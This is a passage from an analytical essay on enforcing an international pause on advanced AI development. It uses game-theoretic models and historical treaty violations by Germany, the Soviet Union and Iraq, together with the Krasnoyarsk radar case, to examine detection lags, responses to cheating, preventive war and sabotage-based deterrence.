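The AI Futures Project offered its figures on catastrophe "for the sake of example" in a post it spent less than a week preparing. In Gan's payoffs, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries keep to a 36-month pause and 40% if they race from the start. In the simulation of the same scenario, the chances are 2.3% and 80%. With the simulation's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so it cannot credibly threaten to restart until about six months of safety research have made a race less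 dangerous. The countries can then sustain the agreement from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

A safer scenario doesn't help either. If an unrestricted race by the leader alone carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, instead of the 75% that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the countries would gain less by pausing and would be willing to spend less on monitoring. They could then sustain the agreement only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost.

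The 12-month catch-up time is a guess too. Scher and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. That is less than 6.89 months, so the countries could not sustain the agreement even on the first day unless monitoring were cheaper or the pause were worth more.

Gan also solves the game for one date at a time. A cheater cannot stop and hide again, the injured country cannot forgive or renegotiate, and neither side builds a reputation. In the cartel condition, the prospect of future cooperation kept rivals from cheating, so a model with repeated renewals might support a longer pause. But every finding of cheating in Gan's model is true and public. Real arms control involves false alarms and private intelligence, which would make a pause harder to sustain.

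### Whether being overtaken decides anything

The response window closes when the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In Gan's payoffs, this counts as a strategic defeat, but in the simulation the leader can be overtaken and still be the first to reach the end point, which is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts with 64 times its original compute and reaches the end point first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed.

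Gan concedes that a follower's breakout would not be decisive if winning meant arriving first. The payoff of 3.2 makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the leader can use it against the rival before either side reaches the end point. James Fearon argues that most military gains from AI take years to realise, which counts against this, though cyberattacks might be an exception.

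If only finishing first counted, the leader's own secret programme would be the main danger. Gan's main example assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to one. If the leader must instead complete the whole 18 months of full-speed progress before the follower responds, growing compute also shortens the time this takes, which falls to 6.89 months at month 22.8 for the same monitoring cost. The latest date changes little, but the leader is now the country that most needs watching.

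### How much depends on the growth of compute

Some results hold under other inputs. Gan proves that the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero whenever the leader's position stays frozen and the follower's research capacity keeps growing. In every variation of the rivals' strength, stakes and windows that left any time to respond at the start, less time remained after two years. Doubling the period from the starting point to the end point, from 18 months to 36, moves the latest date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

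The speed of the decline depends on how fast compute grows, which forecasters disagree about. Gan assumes it quadruples every year. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2 times a year, and each tenfold increase in scale will probably add about a year to the time needed to build it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses faster growth, about five times a year from 2030 to 2033. It also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table refits Gan's equations to these rates, keeping the initial six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time.

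| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in research speed | When catch-up time falls to 6.89 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 4 times | Month 11 |
| 5 times (Forethought) | 3.1 times | Month 13 |
| 4 times (Gan) | 2 times | Month 19 |
| 2.2 times (OpenAI's past growth) | 1.5 times | Month 31 |

In the last case, a 36-month pause would have only five months left when the window became too short, so the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. A pause could therefore last its full term if compute grew no faster than OpenAI's has.

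Forethought's own conclusion is more alarming, because it considers a complete intelligence explosion instead of a six-month gap. Forethought calculates that growth in compute would make the explosion 25 times faster by 2033, so one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. A government that needed a month to respond would then be too late. Forethought also points out that a cheater could immediately use every algorithm that the agreement had banned. Gan's model doesn't include these banned algorithms, and adding them would shorten the catch-up time further.

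The model also lets the cheater use the new chips. In Gan's calculations, a secret advance is the follower's normal programme, running at its normal size and growing with the country's total compute. But most of that compute would be in declared data centres under inspection. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant argued that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, which is why the plan restricts algorithms while letting compute grow.

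Gan's equations give very different results for a programme that cannot draw on the declared chips. If the follower could hide its whole research programme but add nothing to it, it would need about 15 months to catch up, whenever it started. A realistic hidden programme would be smaller. Forethought puts China's share of world compute before the deal at 8%, and the central estimate for a hidden Chinese project was 0.5%, a sixteenth of that. With a sixteenth of the compute, the follower's own research would run at a quarter of its normal speed, and catching up would take about 26 months. It may take even longer, because in the model a small programme can copy the leader's methods as quickly as a large one.

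The shrinking window therefore applies mainly to a state that turns its declared data centres to forbidden work, secretly or openly. Inspectors can watch those buildings more closely than they can search a country for hidden ones, so they would probably discover a breach there sooner. A programme in a hidden building is harder to find, but in this model it needs more than a year to catch up, and waiting doesn't make it faster.

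Growth in declared compute still makes hidden programmes harder to rule out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* notes that inspectors must account for a larger percentage of all chips as the total grows. To be sure that no state has hidden 500,000 chips, they must account for 99.75% of a world stock of 200 million. After one more year of growth at Gan's rate, the required share would be 99.94%.

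## Testing the reasoning against past secret breaches

No government has signed a binding limit on AI, so none has secretly broken one, and the models so far use invented payoffs. Governments have secretly cheated on arms agreements, though. Historians know four of these cases in enough detail to ask what the cheater gained and how much of that gain lasted: German rearmament under the Versailles treaty, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium, and a Soviet radar station in Siberia.

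### Germany under the Versailles treaty

The victors of the First World War dictated the Versailles treaty of 1919. The German parliament accepted it under threat of invasion and a continued blockade, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*. The treaty cut the army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Article 205, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they thought desirable. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, puts the number of inspections at 33,381. The inspectors also paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden arms they revealed. They claimed to have received 20 million tips, which is hard to believe because it equals about one tip for every three Germans.

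Inspections worked well against equipment. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles and more than 100,000 machine guns. In a later general inspection, the Allies made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases.

But German officers had moved much of the forbidden work abroad. In the Soviet Union they trained fighter pilots at Lipetsk, experimented with poison gas, and opened a tank school near Kazan in 1929. The German navy paid for a front company in the Netherlands, which designed submarines for foreign customers and drew up prototypes for two types that Germany later built. Germany also put a lot of money into developing weapons, and some of this research didn't need hiding because the treaty set no limit on military spending.

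Part of this came out in December 1926. Social Democrats in the German parliament gave the *Manchester Guardian* evidence of military work in the Soviet Union, and Moscow confirmed it. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors anyway, and the last inspections ended on 1 February 1927. Brigadier Morgan, one of the British inspectors, thought the Allies did so in return for the Locarno Pact of 1925, in which Germany had accepted its western borders. The inspectors' findings of hidden arms stayed secret until a Belgian senator had them published in 1933, according to *Germany's Obligations*, a press report in Papers Past.

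Until then the secret work had produced few weapons. In the spring of 1931 the army had ten tanks, all still in testing. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had mobilised every man it had trained illegally, it would not have matched the French army's active forces, and he thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the hidden troops. He takes the secret research, design and testing more seriously because they kept German industry from falling behind. Still, he calls the effect of all these violations on German strength in the late 1930s debatable.

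The designs and trained men became valuable once a government was willing to pay for expansion. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler openly reintroduced conscription, and that year Britain signed a naval agreement that effectively ended the treaty's limits on the German navy. The army's first secret armament programme, adopted in 1928, had a budget of 350 million marks over five years. By 1938 Hitler's government had raised more than 12 billion through a single shell company, over 30 times as much. Most of the German force of 1939 therefore came from money spent after 1933, but that spending built on the secret work.

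The threat to end the agreement could not deter Germany, because its leaders wanted the agreement to end. In the cartel condition, C was hardly above P for them and may have been below it. Military threats worked better, at least at first. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and disarmament sped up. When France and Belgium occupied it in 1923 over unpaid reparations, the Germans stopped cooperating and inspections largely ceased for almost two years.

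### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and set rules for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

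The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency, ran many of them and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme describes a secret project that used genetic engineering to create disease agents that had never existed in nature. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war.

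In October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, the director of one of the laboratories defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western officials had suspected. American and British leaders pressed Moscow about it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, kept denying it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to shut it down. Western aid later converted the civilian and agricultural sites to lawful work. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

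It is hard to find any advantage the Soviet Union got from the programme. Its delivery systems, sprayers and bomblets carried by aircraft, could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents, but its stockpiles still held older, genetically unmodified strains. The country broke up in 1991 with most of the programme intact. In the lead model, each month of secret work added something to the stock, but b, the yearly benefit from each month of lead, was close to zero.

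The Soviet Union cheated for little gain, but it also risked little from exposure, since the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The people who ran the programme also had different interests from the leaders who would have to answer for it. Leitenberg found that Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. The German army had likewise hidden the extent of its work with the Soviets from its political leaders. The models treat a state as one player, but a military bureau that would bear few of the consequences of exposure may start a programme that its government would refuse if it knew all the risks.

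After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the decision to cheat, but it could have discouraged a rival that was still deciding whether to comply.

### Iraq's hidden enrichment

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to forgo nuclear weapons and place its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. During the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Its main plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, used large magnets to separate the isotopes. The plant had room for 90 separators, and Iraq installed eight. Inspectors, who were checking the material Iraq had declared, missed the programme.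 The programme would probably have produced large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was already under inspection. The IAEA later judged that this could have provided enough material sooner, if Iraq had solved the technical problems.

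A war over Kuwait stopped both efforts. The ceasefire terms of 1991 gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered most of the enrichment work. They began destroying the magnets and flew fresh reactor fuel out of the country, including 68 assemblies enriched to 80%, according to a United Nations report on the inspections. By the end, the IAEA had destroyed, removed or disabled everything Iraq could have used to make a significant amount of weapons material, and it found no sign that Iraq had ever built a bomb. The IAEA also concluded, in findings reprinted by the Acronym Institute, that Iraq had made feed material for its magnets on an industrial scale but only laboratory quantities for centrifuges, the other method it was trying.

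Finding out what Iraq's engineers knew took much longer than destroying their machines. The crash programme came to light only in August 1995, after four years of the most intrusive inspections yet attempted. Iraq told the IAEA that General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes and had just fled the country, had ordered officials to withhold the information. Inspectors also obtained several hundred pages of hidden documents about the role of Iraq's intelligence service. Iraq continued to understate its work on centrifuges and on the bomb's explosive package, according to FAS, an American association of scientists. The knowledge was of little use without equipment, and Iraq had not rebuilt its programme by 2003, when the United States invaded partly because it believed Iraq had done so.

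Iraq lost a war that it had started for other reasons, and the victors then searched the country, so this should not count as a success for detection. If Iraq had waited a few years before invading Kuwait, it might have had the uranium first.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. Each side could build radars to warn of an attack only on its borders and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might guide interceptors. The Soviet Union wanted to close a gap in its warning system to the north-east. Lawful sites in the far north, such as Norilsk, had harsh weather and no infrastructure, so Soviet planners put the radar inland near Krasnoyarsk to save money and trouble. Their cover story was that it tracked objects in space, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk*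 (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts.

The radar building was thirty storeys high, which made it difficult to hide from satellites. The United States spotted it in 1983 and accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation later that year, according to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). It was worried about breakout time. The U.S. government (1988) argued that such radars take years to build and are key to a nationwide defence, so a country that already had them could put up the rest of the defence much sooner.

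The two sides argued over the radar for six years. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the CIA correctly concluded in an internal report in June 1986 that the station was for early warning and that the Soviets had chosen the site partly to save money. That December a Soviet official admitted in an internal note, since published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. In 1987 Soviet scientists let American congressmen tour the site and take more than 1,000 photographs, and Gorbachev offered to suspend construction for a year. The United States would accept only demolition. In August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled the radar, according to *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times).

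Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, so he gave way. In September 1989 he promised to remove the radar without conditions, and the next month his foreign minister publicly called it "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition had begun by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). The response took nearly seven years, but the delay did no lasting harm because the Soviets never finished the radar and a half-built one gave them no benefit.

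### What lasted and what did not

| | Germany | Soviet biological weapons | Iraq | Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100,000 men; no tanks, military aircraft or submarines | No development, production or stockpiling | No nuclear weapons; all nuclear material open to inspection | Warning radars only on the border, facing outward |
| Time hidden | About 6 years before the first major exposure | 14 years from the convention's start | About 9 years | A few years at most |
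| What accumulated | Designs, pilots, tank crews | Strains, production plants, expertise | Separators, uranium feed, weapon design | An unfinished building |
| How it came out | Leak by politicians | Defector | Inspections after a lost war | Satellite |
| Response | Inspectors withdrew | Diplomatic pressure, partial access | Destruction and removal | No new arms treaties until demolition |
| What remained | Designs and skills for open rearmament | Expertise, closed military laboratories | Engineers' knowledge | Nothing useful |

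In these cases, governments could take apart magnets and a radar, but they never took away what the cheater's engineers had learned. The Iraqi case also suggests that knowledge can go unused for years if engineers are denied the equipment. This only weakly supports relying on removing a violator's chips, because Iraq's engineers needed an industrial plant to use what they knew, while a finished AI model can be used without one.

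Germany and the Soviet Union both secretly continued forbidden research for more than a decade, but only Germany followed it with an open buildup. The Soviet plants that could have produced thousands of tons of agent were never ordered to do so. Even in Germany, the secret work may have mattered less than the open buildup, since Hitler would surely have rearmed without it, only more slowly. The comparison shows that a missed breach does the most damage when it speeds up a later buildup, but not how much faster the buildup becomes.

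Detection alone did not resolve any of the cases. The Allies learned of German cheating in 1926 and the Americans learned of the Soviet radar in 1983, but only the Americans got the breach reversed, because Moscow still wanted something from them. Germany had already received its border pact and, in September 1926, a seat in the League of Nations, so by December the Allies had less to withhold.

The German, Soviet and Iraqi programmes stayed hidden for roughly 6, 14 and 9 years, an average of almost ten. These lags are far longer than the eight months or so that is tolerable in the lead model when a lead is permanent. If watchers found covert AI programmes at the historical average rate, they would have about a 10% chance of finding one within a 12-month response window.

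### How little four cases can prove

That 10% is a rough figure from a biased sample. These breaches are famous partly because they went undetected for so long, so the average may overstate the usual lag. The sample also excludes breaches that nobody ever discovered, which biases the average downward. It doesn't include states that considered cheating and decided against it, so it can't be used to estimate how often deterrence works.

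Except for the ABM Treaty, the agreements also differ from a bargain between two rivals because they had more than two parties. The victors imposed the Versailles treaty and then disagreed about enforcing it. France wanted to punish violations by occupying territory, while Britain preferred diplomatic pressure.

The largest gap is that none of these technologies improved itself. A submarine does not help design the next one, and a new strain of anthrax does not speed up the laboratory that made it. We therefore cannot learn from the German or Soviet record how a breach would go if progress compounded.

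Turning secret work into power was also slow. Four and a half years passed between Hitler's announcement of conscription and the outbreak of war, enough time for Germany's neighbours to respond if they had chosen to. The nearest AI equivalent of that announcement is a state openly using its declared data centres for forbidden work, which could leave its rival only a few months to respond.

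## Deciding what to do when cheating is discovered

In January 1961, while American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over a nuclear test ban, the strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what should happen after one side detects a violation. He argued that a violator would not fear detection if it thought it could discourage, dodge or absorb the response. Iklé tried to answer his question, though people usually remember it as rhetorical, according to Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. His earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), considered four consequences for a violator: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé was already dealing with a gain that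 cannot be undone, because a cheater keeps what it learns from a secret nuclear test.

### What each response can undo

Protest does not reduce a capability lead gained by cheating. Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". He also warned that the government that had been cheated might not want to risk its other policies to counter an evasion that had already succeeded.

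Sanctions reduce what the violator earns but do not remove its lead. Iklé thought they would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. They can also push a violator to settle. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with an important part in the North's decision to accept limits on its nuclear programme.

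Resuming one's own programme is what Iklé called a restorative measure. He doubted that it would deter much, because a violator who expected nothing worse would be playing a game of "heads you lose, tails we're even". The odds are even better for the violator when the gains from cheating accumulate and cannot be undone, because it remains ahead after both sides resume. This is true even where the threat to resume is credible, as it usually is in Gan's model of a pause.

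Iklé had more confidence in punishment that left the violator worse off than before it cheated. The injured country would have to make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

The injured state could also demand that the cheater destroy what it gained. That works for chips, but not for copied weights or what the engineers have learned. Sabotage and attack can't remove those gains either, though both can slow a programme or stop it from growing, and an attack can destroy far more equipment than sabotage can.

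The lead model from earlier sections gives rough numbers for these choices. Suppose the injured state discovers that the violator has a permanent lead of 12 months, and each month of lead is worth 0.25 a year to the violator. If the violator had complied, it would be earning 3 a year.

| Response | Lead left, months | Violator's yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, but keep the agreement | 12 | 6 |
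| Resume racing | 12 | 4 |
| Resume racing and impose sanctions that cost the violator 1 a year | 12 | 3 |
| Resume racing and destroy or sabotage enough to remove half the lead | 6 | 2.5 |
| Resume racing and obtain the violator's weights and methods | 0 | 1 |

Sanctions reduce the violator's benefit to what it would have gained by complying, but only while the injured state maintains them. The last two responses are harder to arrange and require either the violator's consent or the use of force by the injured state. If the lead halved every year, simply resuming would cut the violator's benefit from 4 to 2.5 within a year, and the injured state would have much less reason to try a more dangerous response.

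### Why the violator's promises are worth little

A violator caught partway through might offer to behave well once its AI is stronger. War is costly, so both states should prefer almost any settlement to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fight anyway. A state that is becoming stronger cannot bind itself to ignore its future strength, and its rival knows this. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

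Fearon's argument gives an exact condition for when an attack pays. Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 a year in total, such as influence over a region. The injured state would win a war today with probability p, and the winner would take everything for good. Fighting would cost the injured state the equivalent of c a year for ever. A benefit that arrives next year is worth δ as much as the same benefit now, where δ is the discount factor. A value of 0.95 corresponds to the 5% discount rate used earlier. War today is then worth

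(p − c)/(1 − δ).

Suppose the violator's new AI will lower the injured state's winning chance by Δ next year. From then on, the violator will offer only enough to make peace as good as war, which by then is worth (p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ). To prevent an attack now, the most the violator can do is give up everything for this year, which is worth 1. Attack pays when

(p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ).

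Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c).

With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and dividing by 0.95 gives a shift of about 3.2 percentage points. The losses from war would equal two full years of the whole prize, yet the injured state would start one to keep its chance of winning from falling from 50% to 46%.

The threshold is low because temporary compensation has to make up for a permanent loss. The injured state would accept 0.4 a year to avoid a war today, so the violator can add at most 0.6 by handing over everything this year. A loss of 3.2 percentage points in every later year is also worth about 0.6 today.

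Fearon stresses that the injured state in this argument attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. He cites German leaders in 1914, who watched Russian power grow and expected Russia to push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise otherwise, but it was clear that nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon adds that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

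The 3-point threshold also depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model the rising state makes them, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the offers after the shift. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and the two sides are evenly matched, the threshold is then about 14 points at a discount factor of 0.95, or 11 points if the states are extremely patient. Real bargaining would probably fall between the two cases. Powell also shows that several kinds of war share the same mechanism, in which fighting breaks out when power shifts faster than the parties can compensate each other with offers they will still honour later.

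### The shift still to come

The condition includes only future losses. Suppose a covert programme would reduce the injured state's chance of winning from 50% to 30% over two years, by 10 percentage points a year. The table shows the decision at three possible discovery dates, with the other values unchanged.

| Date of discovery | Winning chance now | Fall expected next year | Fall that makes attack pay | Does attack pay? |
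|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10 points | 3.2 points | Yes |
| After one year | 40% | 10 points | 3.7 points | Yes |
| After two years | 30% | None | 4.2 points | No |

A violator is safer once it has finished its shift than if it is caught halfway. The injured state is worse off after two years than after one, but by then it has nothing left to prevent. The violator therefore has a reason to hide until it has finished, and to hurry if it suspects that its rival is close to finding out.

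The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same 20 points arrived at 2 points a year over ten years, the violator could make concessions to offset its opponent's loss each year, and the opponent would never gain by attacking. A slow conversion of AI research into military power would therefore make war less likely. The political scientist Jack Levy adds that even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it crosses an important threshold, and his clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI system that could run its own research or disable an opponent's defences might look like such a threshold.

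The shift in power is usually incomplete when a training run ends. If weapons based on the model need two more years of work, the injured state may discover the model while most of the danger is still ahead. But bombing a data centre would no longer remove the model, so the injured state might have to attack the factories, the armed forces or the government instead.

### When war costs more than losing

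If c is greater than p, no shift is large enough to justify a war. Fighting is then worth less than zero, while peace is never worth less than zero because a rival can take no more than the whole prize. The injured state therefore does better to give up everything than to attack.

In the example, the cut-off comes slightly sooner. Even if the injured state expected to lose everything next year, it could still hold the whole prize this year, so attacking is worthwhile only if p − c is greater than 0.05. With a winning chance of 50%, no shift justifies war once c reaches 0.45. Below that level, the cost of war has surprisingly little effect on the threshold, which rises only from 3.2 points to 4.7 as c goes from 0.1 to 0.4.

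Nuclear weapons push the cost of war far beyond the cut-off. If a nuclear exchange would be ten times as bad as losing the whole prize for ever, and an ordinary war has a c of 0.1, then a chance of nuclear escalation above 3.5% is enough to bring c to 0.45. Two nuclear powers should therefore rarely fight a preventive war over influence or trade, however quickly one of them is gaining.

This protection weakens if a government believes that losing means destruction, because peace might then be worth much less than zero to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this outcome "trampling" and suggests that a government might risk nuclear war to prevent it. If Fearon is right that the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons will survive advanced AI, trampling is much less likely. But Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an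 attack even if such a strike were impossible.

Powell describes another reason to attack, the cost of guarding against a threat indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent deterrence "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. At a 5% discount rate, spending a fixed sum every year forever costs as much as spending 20 times that sum today, so a war that was sure to end the threat for less than that would look cheaper than deterrence. The United States kept paying for deterrence instead. A state that had to race indefinitely against a rival that had cheated it would face the same comparison.

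### What a strike can buy

In Fearon's model, war settles the dispute for good, but governments have more often considered limited strikes, which only delay a programme. The value of a strike depends on how long the delay lasts.

Suppose the two sides now share the prize equally and the coming shift would permanently reduce the injured state's share by 20 points. At a 5% discount rate, a strike that delayed the shift by two years would be worth 0.38, and one that delayed it by one year would be worth 0.2. An ordinary war means a loss of 2 in this example, so a strike that gained a two-year delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of starting such a war were below about 19%. For a one-year delay, the chance would have to be below 10%. If the strike could start the nuclear war described above, the limit for a two-year delay would be 0.2%.

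The delay is hard to measure even afterward. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which could have made plutonium, before it began operating. Within about a year, Iraq was working on the secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991. Historians disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit more money and people to the effort. Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. The delay may therefore be longer when the target state cannot easily replace what it has lost.

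The Israeli and American strikes on Iran's main enrichment sites, which began in June 2025, show how uncertain the result of using force can be. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later claimed one to two years. The strikes heavily damaged the plants, but the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had previously estimated at about 440 kg. Iran's scientists had also spent decades learning how to build centrifuges, and Israel killed only some of them.

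Of these examples, enriched uranium is the most like a finished AI model, because a state can move it before an attack and use it later in another building. But uranium is much harder to hide than model weights, because it cannot be copied and inspectors could in principle find and weigh all of it.

### Attacking on suspicion

The discussion so far has assumed that the injured state knows what its rival is doing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, and may make in secret. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

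Suppose a hidden programme would do the injured state 10 units of harm if it succeeded, and a strike would certainly stop it but do the state 2 units of harm. The strike is worthwhile whenever the chance that the programme exists is above 20%. If the strike had only an even chance of working, that threshold would rise to 40%. A government with a reliable weapon would therefore act on weaker evidence and hit more innocent targets. Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model, more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that were not arming.

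In an earlier example, a government that found one suspicious building was 53% sure that its rival was cheating, which is above both thresholds here. A government that used these numbers would attack despite a 47% chance of being wrong.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had not rebuilt its programme, so the invasion delayed nothing, and it cost far more than a limited strike would have.

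David Lake, another political scientist, explained on the blog Duck of Minerva that the new element in the model is the delay between investing in weapons and becoming stronger, which gives the other side time to attack. Debs and Monteiro themselves stress American dominance and the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another post on the blog objected that a rational model can predict a preventive war without being the right explanation of it. A government's fears and its usual way of interpreting evidence might explain the same decision.

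Roberts gives the smaller example of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which the United States bombed in 1998 after attacks on two American embassies in Africa. The United States never persuaded its critics that the plant had made weapons, and Roberts thinks episodes like this made allies doubt American evidence in later disputes. A mistaken strike on a suspected AI programme could therefore make it harder to win support for acting against a real one.

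Inspections in a restraint agreement therefore protect states that comply as well as states harmed by cheating. A state that can show what its data centres are doing removes its rival's reason to attack on suspicion. A suspicion of hidden chips is harder to disprove, because inspecting a state's known data centres cannot rule out secret ones.

### Sabotage as a standing threat

Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that states unable to make believable promises face a significant risk of war before one of them builds superintelligence.

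In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this danger. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, a name that recalls the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of overwhelmingly powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that expecting this would lead each state to hold back. They believe this threat already exists. To make it safer, they suggest that governments clarify how they would escalate and keep large data centres away from cities.

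The proposal deals with accumulating gains more directly than cartel punishments do. Sabotage during a training run prevents part of the gain, so it does not have to cancel that part afterwards. If saboteurs could make a programme lose three months of work in every four, its lead would grow at a quarter of the speed.

Nuclear retaliation can deter even when it comes after an attack, because the attacker knows it will suffer. Sabotage, by contrast, works only if the injured state finds the project, recognises how advanced it is and acts before the violator finishes and copies its model. The threat of sabotage is therefore strongest against a state that uses its large, declared data centres for forbidden work, and much weaker against one that spreads 500,000 chips over a hundred ordinary-looking sites.

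Sabotage also invites countermeasures. Mueller lists three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: make the projects harder to damage, threaten to retaliate, or reward the other side for leaving them alone. The first includes concealment, so a state that fears sabotage may hide even its lawful work, which makes cheating harder for its rival to detect. Retaliation is difficult when an attack is small or deniable, because the victim may not know whom to blame. A state whose secret programme is sabotaged also cannot complain without admitting that the programme exists. This may make sabotage of covert programmes less likely to escalate, and so more tempting.

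*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the contest between the United States and China. In its simplest game, played once, both states would see the highest economic growth if they cooperated. But each does better by adopting a policy of sabotage whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other.

This result is a problem for the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, which works only if each state believes it will be left alone if it holds back. In Root's first game, a state that holds back is still sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to hold back. In his later versions, destabilising new weapons, the possibility of a first strike and repeated play all make the competition worse, even though repeated play usually helps cartels. He finds that conditions for cooperation could appear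 once the states count the growing risk of a catastrophe that harms both. His conclusions, like Gan's, depend on payoffs that nobody has measured.

Fearon illustrates the first-strike problem with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction cannot help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Peace between two states is self-enforcing only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined costs of war. If war costs each side 0.1, a first strike would have to raise a state's chance of winning by more than 20 points to make every peaceful bargain unsafe. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves, and thinks that large ones mostly make other disputes harder to settle. The discovery of a secret AI programme would start such a dispute, and each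 side would have reason to worry about the other's next move.

*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that opinions differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely.

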